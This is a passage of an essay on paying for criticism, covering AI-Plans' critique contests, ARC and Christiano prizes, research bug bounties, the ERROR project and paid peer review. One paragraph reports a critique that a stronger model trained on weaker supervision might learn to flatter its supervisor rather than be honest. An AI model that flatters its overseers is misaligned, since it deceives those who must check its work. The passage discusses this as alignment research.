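The five December judges scored 15 anonymised critiques of eight plans. The judges were Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute; Ramana Kumar of DeepMind; Peter Park, a researcher at MIT; Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who led the AI unit of the French organisation EffiSciences; and an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab.

The judges often disagreed about what a good critique was. One entrant, Alvin, criticised a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro to use mathematical proofs to guarantee that AI is safe. Alvin argued that a proof applies to a simplified model of the world, and reality can differ from it. For example, an attacker can change data in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring parts of the chip, which a proof about the software alone would miss. Segerie gave the critique 8.5 out of 10 for accuracy, his highest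 mark for accuracy, and Soares gave it 0. Soares thought the real problem was that nothing you could prove about a highly capable program would convince you it was safe.

Soares's objection is more fundamental. If he is right, the gap between proofs and hardware hardly matters, but that doesn't make Alvin's point inaccurate. Segerie seems to have judged whether the criticism was right, and Soares whether it was the one that mattered most. Soares gave the 14 critiques he scored an average rating of 2.5, and he repeatedly complained that they were shallow or ignored whether the plan would help to stop AI from killing everyone.

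Another critique raised much the same problem as the ELK vault. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, OpenAI researchers trained a stronger model on labels from a weaker one, to stand in for people supervising AI more capable than themselves. The participant Tetraspace objected that the stronger model might learn to flatter its supervisor instead of being honest, because both lead to the same answers whenever the supervisor can judge correctly. ARC would have treated this as a standard counterexample. At AI-Plans, the critique averaged 3.6 out of 10. Segerie found it unclear, and the anonymous judge disliked its concepts. In reviewing a rival critique, the same judge said the paper gave substantial evidence against this worry, because the stronger model did not simply copy the weaker one's errors.

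That finding is relevant to what models usually learn, but it can't refute a worst-case objection, because the model might still copy errors in cases the researchers didn't test. Contest organizers who want decisive counterexamples have to tell judges which of these standards to use.

Scores also depended on which judges read a critique. AI-Plans averaged all the marks a critique received. Most judges gave separate marks for accuracy and communication, while Soares usually gave a single rating, so his opinion counted half as much as theirs. Only Segerie and Soares scored Alvin's critique of the proof-based plan. Park didn't, because Tegmark was his mentor. The critique averaged 5.5 and won nothing. If only Segerie and Soares had judged the contest, it would have beaten the critiques that came second and third.

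Lorenzo Venieri won first prize, with an average score of 7.5, for assessing a DeepMind paper on learning from human preferences. Nicholas Kees and a user called Janus came second, with 6.9, for a critique of their own plan, "cyborgism". AI-Plans said a critique by Momom2 and AIPanic had the third-highest average, 6.3, but two critiques by Alvin of another DeepMind paper averaged 6.7 and 6.4 in the same list. The difference between these scores means little with so few judges per critique, and AI-Plans didn't explain the discrepancy, which may be due to an unstated rule or a mistake.

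### What happened to the plans

AI-Plans intended the critiques to improve the plans. It promised to pass the main points to researchers, and its site let an author choose which critiques to address and post a new version. In January 2024 AI-Plans said the site had been useful to several alignment researchers. There seems to be no public example of an author revising a plan because of a critique-a-thon. Many of the plans critiqued in December were finished papers from large AI companies, whose authors had little reason to post a second version on a small website.

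The site's ranking method also limited the effect of a single decisive objection. It added the votes for a plan's strengths and subtracted the votes for its vulnerabilities. A plan with one fatal flaw that got 20 votes and five minor strengths that got five votes each would score +5 and rank above a plan with no votes. In ARC's game, the fatal flaw would have been enough to reject the plan.

AI-Plans planned to hold a critique-a-thon every two months and said that participation was increasing. A past participant, who had helped the site and admitted to being biased in its favour, recommended the December 2023 event partly because engagement had been very low before and the money was easy to win. No later critique-a-thon seems to have taken place. *AI-Plans (website)* (Kumar, 2024), a forum page of posts about the site, still listed the December results as the latest in the series almost a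 year later. In 2025 the co-organiser of AI-Plans' *AI Safety Law-a-thon*, an event for lawyers and technical researchers, cited the December 2023 judges as evidence of the group's record.

By then AI-Plans had moved towards building things. In spring 2025 it ran a week-long event on measuring alignment. Its *AI Alignment Evals Hackathon* reports that 159 people attended. That summer it invited teams to spend five weeks developing alignment methods. In the comments on *Directly try solving alignment for 5 weeks*, the organiser reported 298 sign-ups but said the programme had started two weeks late and gone extremely badly because of his own disorganisation. He had promised personal feedback to the first 300 applicants and greatly underestimated how long it would take. For the next event he planned to give feedback to at most 100 people, half of whom would pay $10 for it.

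### What an objection cost

Christiano's prize and the December critique-a-thon both paid critics, so their prices can be roughly compared. ARC's spending is harder to compare because most of it went to proposals.

| | Christiano, 2018 | ELK prizes, 2022 | AI-Plans, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Christiano, the target | ARC, which had set the problem | Five researchers, though not all of them scored every critique |
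| What a critic had to do | Persuade Christiano that a problem would survive natural repairs | Describe a possible world in which a strategy fails | Earn high marks for accuracy and communication |
| Prize money | $10,000 | $274,000 | $1,000 |
| Average cost | $3,333 per winning contribution | $4,893 per rewarded proposal | $67 per critique scored |

AI-Plans appears to have paid about a fiftieth as much per critique as Christiano, but its figure includes every critique the judges scored, while his includes only the winners. If a critique needs an average score of at least 7 to count as useful, AI-Plans got one for $1,000. If it instead needs at least a 6 from Soares, AI-Plans got none. The figures also leave out the judges' time, which for a contest this small probably cost more than the prizes.

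The price of an objection is also a poor guide to its value to the sponsor. Christiano could easily have collected a hundred possible problems with iterated amplification for $67 each, but he already had more problems than he could investigate. He lacked a good reason to think that one of them was insoluble. ARC could produce its own objections and was short of proposals that would survive them. AI-Plans was trying to fill a public catalogue, so a cheap critique of moderate quality was worth more to it than to Christiano or ARC.

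## Bounties for errors that can be checked

Two judges at the December 2023 critique-a-thon gave the same critique almost opposite marks for accuracy. Engineers who receive a report of a security hole rarely disagree that widely, because they can try the attack and see whether it works. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) say that bounties for these reports have contributed significantly to the security of technology firms, though they wrote as researchers at Google, which runs its own bounty programme.

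Someone still has to try each reported attack to see whether it works. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) examined 9,942 publicly disclosed reports from HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders for finding security bugs, and found that 1,400 (14%) were invalid. The share among all reports could be higher, since companies may be less inclined to publish the ones they rejected.

Errors in research papers are generally harder to check than errors in software, but easier to check than errors in essays. Anyone with the data and code can rerun a calculation, but people may still disagree about whether it was the right one. Several psychologists have tried paying people to find errors in papers, and their results give some idea of how much a bounty reduces the judges' discretion.

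One of them, Ruben Arslan, had to correct a published paper twice after someone reanalysed the data and found coding errors. In *Bug Bounty Program*, he offers to pay anyone who finds a mistake in his work. A typo or an omitted citation earns a beer, if he and the finder ever meet. A coding error that changes a number in a supplement earns €10. He promises to pay within about two months or explain why he thinks the report is wrong, and to post a note about it either way. Like Paul Christiano in 2018, he judges criticism of his own work, but a critic depends much less on his goodwill if they can show that his code gives a different number from his paper.

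### Five critics and one manuscript

In 2020 Arslan was the neutral arbiter when a group of researchers hired critics for a colleague's study. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020) explain in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* that the critics would ideally have joined before data collection and criticised each step. That would have taken as long as the study itself, so Nicholas Coles and three co-authors volunteered a finished manuscript they were about to submit to a journal.

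Twenty-two people expressed interest. The organisers randomly chose five, one for each area: the psychology of emotion, research design, statistics, computational reproducibility (whether the code produces the reported numbers) and a wildcard. Each received $200 and had three weeks to look for errors, with full access to the materials, data and code. For each new fault that Arslan accepted, the organisers gave charity $100 if it was a major issue that might invalidate the study's inferences, $20 if it was a minor problem with reproducing the results and $10 if the authors could easily fix it.

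The critics sent in 107 reports, which Arslan reduced to 18 separate issues, five of them major. The major issues accounted for $500 of the $660 in donations, so the other 13 must have been three at $20 and ten at $10. With the critics' fees, the exercise cost $1,660, or $332 per major issue. These figures leave out the time spent by the authors and by Arslan, who had to read about six reports for every issue he accepted.

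Two of the major issues were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation (the procedure experimenters use to change the factor whose effects they are studying). The others were a poorly designed and described power analysis (a calculation of how many participants a study needs), a misreported statistical test in the supplement, and missing information about the sample.

Some of these faults were easier to check than others. Anyone can rerun a test and compare the result with the number in the supplement. Deciding that a manipulation has a serious limitation takes some knowledge of psychology, and the authors might reasonably have disagreed. But the criticism that was hardest to verify may have been the most valuable, because correcting a misreported test usually means changing a line of text, while a flawed manipulation may mean collecting new data. Coles and his co-authors held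 back the manuscript and began a new study to address some of the criticisms.

Lakens and Tiokhin concluded firmly only that a red team of this kind is feasible. They had one manuscript, which its authors had volunteered, and no ordinary peer reviewers to compare the critics with. They had paid the fees partly because they feared that critics paid only by bounty might find little and earn nothing.

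The bonuses don't seem to have mattered much. In interviews, the critics said the donations had not strongly motivated them and that they were happy to look for problems for decent pay. Tiokhin later told Trial and Error that the critics had enjoyed being paid for something they would normally do for free. The organisers had considered offering co-authorship instead of money, but a critic who hopes to be an author has a reason to overlook problems that would make the paper unpublishable.

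### Paying people to check influential papers

Arslan went on to help run a larger programme, Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research (ERROR), with Malte Elson and Ian Hussey of the University of Bern. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the programme has 250,000 Swiss francs to spend between February 2024 and January 2028. Its staff choose influential papers, mostly in psychology, and find a suitable reviewer for each. One of its aims is to estimate whether systematic error-checking is worth the money.

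According to Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer earns up to 1,000 francs for checking a paper, plus a bonus that rises with the seriousness of the errors, up to 2,500 francs for the worst, such as those that lead to a retraction. The paper's authors get 250 francs for supplying data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

Unlike an entrant to an essay contest, an ERROR reviewer who finds nothing still gets the basic fee, so a careful reviewer can take on a paper that looks sound and still be paid. The bonus encourages reviewers to keep looking, but also to exaggerate, so ERROR's staff decide how serious the errors are. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, they first send the findings to the paper's authors, who can defend themselves before ERROR makes a recommendation.

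ERROR also asks authors for permission before reviewing their work, because it often needs data that only they can provide and because Elson wanted researchers to be willing to take part. By August 2024 it had selected 134 papers and received permission to review only 17. Few of the other authors had replied. At that rate, ERROR would have to select nearly 800 papers to reach its target of 100 reviews.

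Requiring consent also makes the results hard to generalise, because authors who suspect a problem can avoid discovery by ignoring an email. Suppose that 10% of the papers whose authors agreed contain a major error, compared with 30% of the rest. The true rate among all 134 would be about 27%, but ERROR would find a rate of about 10%.

The first author to take part, University of Iowa neuroscientist Jan Wessel, was an unusually easy case. He had gone to college with Elson, and the two discussed which paper to submit. Wessel says in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* that he wanted a paper he had written alone, so that no former student would suffer if the reviewer found something terrible.

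Reviewers are also hard to recruit. They need considerable technical skill and no conflict of interest, and many of the people who qualify are doctoral students or recent graduates. These young researchers might reasonably hesitate to say publicly that a senior colleague's best-known paper is wrong, since doing so could damage their careers and 1,000 francs would be little compensation.

In July 2025, the statistician Andrew Gelman published a letter, *The ERROR project*, in which Elson said that ERROR had completed four reviews. At that pace, it would finish about 11 by January 2028. At ERROR's rates, payments for four reviews would have totalled at most about 15,000 francs, or 6% of the budget. The programme seems to have been short of willing authors and suitable reviewers, and it is not clear that larger bonuses would have helped it find either.

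### What the reviewers found

At least six of ERROR's reports are now public. One found a major error, one found moderate errors and the rest found only small ones. With so few papers, the true rate of major errors could be anywhere from below 1% to 64%, and that range doesn't account for the authors who declined.

The major error was in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues on police killings in the United States. The researchers compared regions and concluded that police killed Black people disproportionately often where white residents showed more implicit prejudice. They measured prejudice with the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words and pictures. They said the relationship held after accounting for the major demographic differences between regions.

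The problem was how they measured disproportion. They used a difference between two proportions, roughly the Black share of the people killed minus the Black share of the population. Suppose that police in every region kill Black residents at exactly twice the rate of other residents. The difference still varies a great deal:

| Black share of residents | Black share of people killed | Difference |
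|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points |
| 15% | 26.1% | 11.1 points |
| 30% | 46.2% | 16.2 points |

Police behave identically in all three regions, but the third looks more than three times as bad as the first. If prejudice scores are also higher in regions with more Black residents, they will appear to predict police behaviour even though they only reflect the regions' racial makeup.

When the reviewer used a model that accounted better for population, the relationship between killings and racial prejudice was no longer statistically significant. Killings were still more disproportionate where people more strongly associated Black faces with weapons. *Error report for: Hehman et al. (2018)* recommended that Hehman et al. seek a correction from the journal, because an important part of their paper's summary was unsupported.

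The moderate errors were in a 2020 paper by Lades and colleagues on people's moods during the COVID-19 pandemic. About five in every 100 tests on random data will appear significant, so researchers who run many tests are supposed to apply a stricter standard. The paper said it had done this, but it applied the stricter standard only in the supplement. Of the 42 results reported as significant in the article, 11 did not meet that standard. The paper also treated several surveys from the same person as if they came from different people. *Error report for Lades et al. (2020)* recommended a correction but concluded that the main findings stood.

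The other reports found less serious errors. A reviewer of a 2014 paper by Cikara and colleagues repaired code that no longer ran, then found rounding discrepancies and a typo. The paper was highly cited, but a year earlier nobody could have reproduced its results from the available materials. According to *Error report for Cikara et al. (2014)*, it now has clean, public code. That code may help later researchers more than the corrected typo, but a bonus based on the severity of errors does not reward a reviewer for it. *Error report for Joel et al. (2017)*, about a study that used machine learning to predict romantic attraction, likewise found minor errors and did not recommend a correction.

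A thorough check of Wessel's paper turned up many small mistakes. In part of the paper, he reviewed published studies of a task in which people respond to one signal and hold back at another, and he argued that about 40% of them had set the task up badly. Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford University, rechecked a tenth of the studies in the review and found some values that Wessel had copied wrongly. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all the studies. They found more mistakes and introduced a few new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had made the same error somewhere and missed it.

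None of these mistakes affected the paper's results, and the journal's editor saw no need for a correction. Each mistake was easy to confirm, but readers learn only that a partial check did not overturn Wessel's estimate that 40% of these studies were badly designed.

### Putting a price on severity

Confirming that an error exists doesn't establish how much it matters. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that influenced European governments' decisions to cut spending. In 2013 a doctoral student, Thomas Herndon, tried to reproduce its results for a class and found that a crucial calculation included only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Anyone could confirm this by opening the spreadsheet. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the error but maintained that their overall conclusion was sound. Elson cites the case as an argument for systematic checking.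 But a bounty programme would have had to decide whether the error was minor or major, and economists could have disagreed about that for years.

ERROR's categories depend on whether an error affects a paper's core conclusions, so someone has to decide what those conclusions are. About a quarter of the significant results in the paper by Lades and colleagues disappeared, but ERROR called the errors moderate because the main findings remained. In the paper by Hehman and colleagues, one relationship disappeared and another remained. ERROR called that error major, partly because of what "an intuitive reading" of the paper's summary would lead people to believe. Both decisions seem sensible, but rerunning the code is not enough to reach either of them.

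Bounties, like essay prizes, can favour faults that are quick to find. The Lakens red team raised as much for charity from ten trivial faults as from one that threatened the study's conclusions. ERROR's bonuses rise more steeply with severity, which reduces the temptation to look for trivial faults. But the reviewer's pay then depends more on how severe an error is judged to be, so it is more important to judge severity correctly.

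ERROR has some interest in finding serious errors, because it hopes to persuade research funders to pay for error-checking and such findings would strengthen its case. Most of its verdicts so far have been mild, so there is little sign that this has biased it. The authors' right to reply should also make it harder for ERROR to exaggerate a finding.

One reader of Elson's letter imagined a simpler abuse, in which an author plants a mistake, tells a friend where to find it and splits the bounty. A leader of the project replied that ERROR doesn't let authors nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson added that the paper would first have to become influential, which takes a lot of work for a reward of a few thousand francs. The reader's concern may be stronger if journals start paying for errors found in new papers before publication, because an author would then have to wait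 only months for the money.

### Errors in the aim

Errors in mathematics are harder to dispute. For example, someone might notice that n² + n + 41 is prime when n is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and claim that it is prime for every whole number. The claim holds for the first 40 cases, but when n is 40, the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This counterexample could take an afternoon to find but only a few seconds to check. A judge who dislikes the critic, or badly wants the claim to be true, still has to accept the counterexample.

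Bounties should therefore suit alignment researchers who can state their claims this precisely. A theorem with every assumption written out would have prevented most of the dispute between ARC and one of its entrants over whether a counterexample worked.

The two sides could still have disagreed about how much the counterexample mattered. The author of the claim about primes could make it true by adding "for n below 40". The error was trivial if the author needed only the first 20 cases, but it made the claim useless if the author needed all of them. A fair price for the counterexample depends on what the author wanted the claim for, which may not appear in the mathematics.

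Bounties on AI forecasts have the same limitation. Suppose a forecaster writes that some measure of AI's abilities doubles every seven months, but the accompanying program doubles it every four. After 28 months the program has multiplied the measure by 128 instead of 16. A stranger could find this mistake, and the forecaster could pay a bounty for it without discussing philosophy or politics. But a critic who thinks the measure has little to do with whether AI will transform the economy can't point to a line of code that proves it. A bounty for errors in the program wouldn't cover that, even if the objection made the forecast worthless.

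Poldrack noticed this narrowing when he reviewed Wessel's paper for ERROR. He said he only wanted to know whether Wessel had done the work correctly, whereas in ordinary peer review he would look for problems with the design or interpretation. He found this kind of review a lot more fun, but nobody was paying him to ask whether the study was worth doing.

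## Paid and unpaid criticism compared

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that paid some critics of effective altruism, or of an alignment plan, and left others unpaid. The closest evidence comes from academic journals, which ask researchers to criticise each other's manuscripts, usually without pay. At least three have tried paying reviewers.

### Paying journal referees

Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran the only fully randomised trial of the three, which they reported in *What Policies Increase Prosocial Behavior?* They assigned 1,500 referees at the Journal of Public Economics to four groups. The first group had the usual six weeks to write a report, and the second had four. The third also had four weeks, but its referees would earn $100 if they met the deadline. The fourth group was told that the journal would publish how long each referee took.

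In *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, Cotton, Alam and colleagues tested a $250 payment for reviewers at a medical journal. From September 2023 to March 2024, the journal alternated every two weeks between invitations with the offer and invitations without it. Everyone invited in the same fortnight got the same letter, so the trial was not fully randomised. If reviewers were unusually busy in one fortnight, that affected only one group, and about a dozen fortnights were too few to be sure that such accidents cancelled out.

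Biology Open ran an even looser trial in the second half of 2024, covering all the manuscripts assigned to two of its ten academic editors (Gorelick and Clark, 2025, *Fast & Fair peer review*). Reviewers signed contracts in advance. Some received £220 per manuscript, and others received £600 a quarter to review up to three manuscripts. In spring 2025, the journal extended the £220 version to most new submissions.

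| Journal | Assignment | Sample | Payment | Invitations accepted | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal of Public Economics | Random | 1,500 referees | $100 for meeting a four-week deadline | Little or no change | About 8 days faster than the same deadline without pay | Little or no change |
| Critical Care Medicine | Alternating fortnights | 715 invitations | $250 per review | 53% paid, 48% unpaid | 11 days paid, 12 unpaid | Median score of 75 out of 100 in both groups |
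| Biology Open, 2024 | By editor | 20 manuscripts in the scheme, 65 outside it | £220 per manuscript or £600 a quarter | — | 4.6 working days on average | No significant difference |
| Biology Open, 2025 | By whether a contracted reviewer was available | Most direct submissions | £220 per manuscript | 67% paid, 23% unpaid | 5.5 working days paid, 37.7 unpaid | Fewer low-scoring reports when paid |

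In the economics trial, the shorter deadline had a larger effect than the money. The deadline alone reduced the median time from 48 days to 36, and the $100 reduced it by about eight more days. The threat of publication had a smaller effect, mainly on tenured professors, who responded less to deadlines and cash.

The $250 offered to reviewers at *Critical Care Medicine* seems to have worked mostly by getting people to finish their reviews. Among those who accepted the invitation, about 94% of the people offered payment submitted a review, compared with 88% of the others. The difference in acceptance rates was small enough to be due to chance, as Cotton, Alam and colleagues acknowledged in *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*. Overall, 49.8% of invitations with an offer produced a review, compared with 42.2% of those without.

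The journal paid $51,500 for 206 reviews. At the unpaid rate, the same 414 invitations would have produced about 175. The money therefore bought roughly 31 additional reviews at about $1,640 each, and 85% of it went to people who would have reviewed for free. This estimate is uncertain, because the data are also compatible with almost no effect. The 2022 criticism contest must also have paid for some posts that would have appeared anyway, but no one can work out how many without an unpaid group for comparison.

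Biology Open's results look far more impressive. According to 2025 figures in Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days*, an editor needed about 1.5 invitations to get one completed review under the paid scheme and about five under the old one. Payment probably explains only part of this. The paid reviewers had already signed up to a pool, so the comparison is partly between people who had said they were willing to review and people who hadn't. The paid reviewers also had a strict deadline and got nothing if their review was late or poor. Critical Care Medicine offered a similar sum without a pool, a strict deadline or a quality condition, and its paid reviews came in one day sooner than its unpaid ones.

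The manuscripts also differed. Gorelick (2026), in *Biology Open 2025*, explained that the old process still handled papers on subjects for which the journal had no contracted reviewer, as well as papers that the publisher's other journals had rejected and passed on. He took the steady acceptance rate, between 33% and 35% for three years, as a sign that reviewing was as rigorous as before. This is weak evidence, because a journal could accept the same share of papers while choosing worse ones. The quality ratings are also weak evidence, because the editors who gave them apparently knew which reviewers were on contract and, in the pilot, used a scale with only three levels.

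Running the pilot cost more than paying the reviewers. According to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?* (2025), reviewers received £16,820 of the £50,000 to £60,000 total, and most of the rest went on staff, software and legal fees. Quarterly payments were worse value than payment per manuscript. A reviewer paid £600 a quarter is cheaper than one paid £220 a manuscript only if they complete all three reviews.

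These trials suggest that when an editor invites a suitable person and pays a modest fee, the criticism is about as good as before. Apart from the payment, a criticism contest differs from this arrangement in nearly every respect. The editor chose the manuscript, whereas contest entrants choose their target. Referees got the same fee whether their report was favourable or hostile, and the manuscript's authors didn't decide whether they deserved it. Nearly everyone who finished was paid, while about nine in ten eligible entrants to the 2022 contest got nothing. So the trials don't show whether a contest leads people to exaggerate, flatter the judges or avoid subjects the sponsor dislikes. To find out, researchers would have to recruit a group of potential critics, offer a prize to a random half of them, and have people with no stake in the target read all the criticism without knowing who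 had been offered the prize.

### Does a small payment backfire?

The best-known evidence that payment can reduce effort comes from two experiments in Israel, reported in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). In the first, 160 students at the University of Haifa had 45 minutes to answer 50 questions like those in an IQ test. Each received 60 shekels (about $17) for turning up. One group of 40 got nothing more, and the other groups got 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer.

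Students who were paid nothing extra answered 28.4 questions correctly on average, while those paid 0.1 shekels, about three US cents, answered only 23.1. The two better-paid groups averaged 34.7 and 34.1, so the higher of those two rates made no difference.

In the other experiment, which is closer to volunteering, 180 high-school pupils went door to door in pairs collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected an average of 239 shekels. Pairs who were promised 1% of what they raised, which the researchers paid separately so that the charity lost nothing, collected 154. Pairs who were promised 10% collected 219. Gneezy and Rustichini suggested that an offer of money changes how people see the task, so that they ask whether the pay is worth the trouble instead of doing their best because it seems the right thing to do.

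People don't seem to expect this. An earlier draft of *Pay Enough* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) describes asking 53 other students to act as employers. Each would earn one shekel for every question a test-taker got right, and could choose to give the test-taker a tenth of it. The vast majority seemed to assume that some pay must be a better incentive than none. On the averages above, an employer who paid would have kept about 21 shekels, compared with 28 for one who didn't.

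Later work has made the result look less general. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, recruited 9,861 people online to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Paying them only a tenth of a cent per 100 points raised effort by 24% compared with no pay for points. The 208 academic experts who forecast the outcome had predicted a 12% fall on average. But pressing keys is duller than writing an essay, so there is less enjoyment for pay to reduce.

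There are also doubts about the older studies. A reanalysis of the intelligence-test data, quoted by Decision Science News, found that scores often differed more between students in the same pay group than between groups. In each of the two better-paid groups, the best student beat the worst by 34 answers. With only 40 people in a group, a few strong students could noticeably shift the average. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, reviewed more than 100 tests of crowding out and complained that typical experiments don't report every measure of performance, so contrary results may go unseen.

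*Don't pay the highly motivated too much* describes a recent experiment with members of the general public in which small and large payments worked equally well while they lasted, but large ones strongly reduced the motivation of people who were keen to begin with. This is a concern for paid criticism, because people prepared to spend a month criticizing a movement they belong to are presumably keen.

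The economics referees are a better guide than students or key-pressers because they were doing skilled critical work that their profession expects for free. After the journal stopped offering them $100, they were no slower than referees who had faced the same deadline without pay. Payment could still discourage essayists from later writing criticism without pay, and no sponsor seems to have checked whether its entrants wrote less criticism afterwards. But if small payments put people off, the danger is greater for a scheme that pays €10 for a coding error than for one with a $20,000 top prize.

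### Two attacks on iterated amplification

Paid and unpaid critics have sometimes criticized the same work, which allows a rougher comparison. The three winners of Paul Christiano's 2018 contest each developed a particular worry about iterated amplification, such as whether an assistant that sees a task only in small pieces can learn corrigibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), criticized the plan as a whole. He published *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* in May 2018, a month after the contest deadline. He said he had written it in mid-March, so he apparently had most of it ready before the $10,000 contest closed.

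Yudkowsky's main complaint was that he couldn't find any single version of the plan in which all the parts worked at once. Whenever he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer seemed to solve it by making another one worse. One example is how closely the AI assistant must resemble the person it learns from. If the copy is nearly perfect, a thousand copies working together may be as trustworthy as the original, but producing such a copy might be as hard as the problem the plan was meant to solve. A rough copy is easier to train, but something in it may be pursuing aims the person doesn't have, and combining a thousand rough copies could make that worse. Yudkowsky thought it was much easier to get a system to do what you want than to get it to do only that.

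He also doubted that many copies, each thinking for a short time and passing on its conclusions, could match one person who thinks about a subject for years. If they can't, the plan would not produce a very capable system even if everything else went well.

This was closer to what Christiano had asked for than the contributions he paid for, because it was about how the repairs interfere with each other. It didn't prove that every repair must fail, and it covered so much that some points got only a few sentences.

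Yudkowsky said bluntly that he thought the difficulties were severe, but warned that he might have misunderstood the plan. He included Christiano's replies in the published text. Christiano agreed that the difficulties were legitimate and largely accepted Yudkowsky's description of them. But he didn't see why they should be so much worse for his plan than for the alternatives, including MIRI's own research, which he thought would run into most of them eventually. He kept working on the approach, as he did after reading the prize entries.

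This comparison only partly separates paid from unpaid criticism. Yudkowsky had no prize to win, but he had a salary from an institute with a rival research programme and had been thinking about the subject for well over a decade. Wei Dai, who won the $5,000, had been questioning Christiano's ideas in public comments before the contest. The prize may have led Dai to write up one worry more carefully than he would have otherwise, but neither man obviously needed to be paid to disagree with Christiano.

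### Two attacks on biological anchors

The other shared target was a report on when transformative AI will arrive, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated as a draft in 2020. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of the day, using several comparisons with biology as "anchors". She then estimated how quickly algorithms would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow, and worked out when somebody could afford the training.

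The anchors ranged from perhaps 10²⁴ operations, for a human brain between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, Cotra's estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The higher figure is 100,000 trillion times the lower one. If the computation a developer could afford doubled every year, it would take about 56 years to cover that range. Cotra gave weight to each anchor, and the median of her forecast was around 2050.

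In December 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is very weak evidence of how much an AI will need, because the AI will work differently and nobody knows how. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but it would be silly to predict that human-level AI will arrive once we can supply a computer with 20 watts. He noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison of computing power in 1988 to forecast human-level machines by about 2010.

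Yudkowsky wrote much of the essay as a dialogue in which he corrects a series of forecasters, one of whom is called "OpenPhil". Some readers found this entertaining and others condescending. He was not writing to please a judging panel like the 2022 contest's, which included Open Philanthropy's chief of staff.

Jennifer Lin's review, which won $20,000 in that contest, was calmer and more patient. She explained Cotra's method for readers who hadn't finished the original, then gave reasons to doubt that the AI designs of 2022 would reach general intelligence just by getting bigger, and questioned what the evolution anchor could establish.

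The evolution anchor is meant to be an upper limit on the computation needed. Evolution found human intelligence by blind search, so a developer with as much computation as evolution used should be able to find it too, even without new ideas. Lin replied that you can't search without something to search through. A million attempts are certain to open a lock if you know its combination has six digits, but they might not be enough if you don't know how many digits there are, or even whether the lock uses a combination. Similarly, nobody knows how to specify a set of possible AI designs that definitely includes a generally intelligent one and is small enough to search. Without such a set, 10⁴¹ operations might not be enough.

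Yudkowsky thought a better idea could make AI possible with far less computation than biology suggests, so it might come much sooner. Lin's argument, by contrast, removed a reason to rule out a much later arrival.

Lin's point also mattered more because of how Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy had replied to Yudkowsky. His reply, published within the month, defended the report more as a way to set rough bounds on the date than as a way to pinpoint it. The evolution anchor is the obvious source of an upper bound, and Lin attacked that anchor. Lin's paid critique examined this question in more depth than Yudkowsky's unpaid one, which was broader and much more hostile.

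Yudkowsky got a fuller response than Lin. Karnofsky replied to him, and Scott Alexander wrote a long explanation of the dispute for his blog. Lin got a prize and the judges' comments, but Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published a detailed reply. Yudkowsky was much better known, which is probably enough to explain the difference. A funder can also respond without a contest, as GiveWell did when it answered the Happier Lives Institute's criticism of deworming in detail before its own contest existed.

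Neither critic clearly changed the forecast. In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI ten years earlier, to about 2040. Yudkowsky had favoured an earlier date, while Lin's argument implied a later one. But Cotra's reasons were largely her own, such as a lower bar for what counts as transformative and more confidence that fairly simple training would be enough.

### Critiques nobody had asked for

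Effective altruism had serious internal critics before anyone offered them prizes. In December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published *Democratising Risk*, a paper on the study of threats to humanity's survival. They argued that the field had come to be dominated by one view, which combines the hope of transforming humanity through technology with a belief in maximising total wellbeing and giving great weight to the very long run. Few people hold that view, and Cremer and Kemp thought it was wrong for so small a group to decide which risks everyone else should run. They wanted a wider range of methods and more democratic control.

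In a forum post accompanying the paper, Cremer said that she and her co-author had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it, and that people had argued about whether they should publish it and whether funders would stop supporting them or their institutions. She called for effective altruism to break up its large funding bodies and depend less on technology billionaires, eleven months before FTX collapsed.

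About ten people wrote *Doing EA Better*, which appeared anonymously in January 2023. Its criticisms ranged from the movement's neglect of outside experts to its habit of putting numbers on things nobody can measure, and much of it was about who holds power. Its proposed reforms included giving ordinary members more say over grants and having major donors hand over control of some of their money. Nick Whitaker objected the next day in a post titled *The EA community does not own its donors' money*.

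Both critiques gave power and funding a central place, which hardly any of the 31 winners of the 2022 contest did. Jan Kulveit's list of ways that money can do harm came closest. Other winners, such as the reviews of CEA and of Open Philanthropy's criminal justice grants, touched on the subject but were mainly about how well an organisation had done a job.

Some contest entrants wrote about power even though they hoped to be paid by the powerful. Sven Rone's entry and the essay on demographics and power that Tan Zhi Xuan had wanted to reward both did so, and both lost. At least some of the difference between paid and unpaid criticism therefore arose when the judges chose the winners, not when the critics chose their subjects. It is impossible to say how much without going through the other losing entries.

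The timing of *Doing EA Better* also exaggerates the contrast. It appeared in January 2023, when the collapse of FTX had given anyone writing about effective altruism more reason to discuss rich donors than contest entrants had in the summer of 2022. Cremer and Kemp are the fairer comparison because they wrote before both the contest and the collapse.

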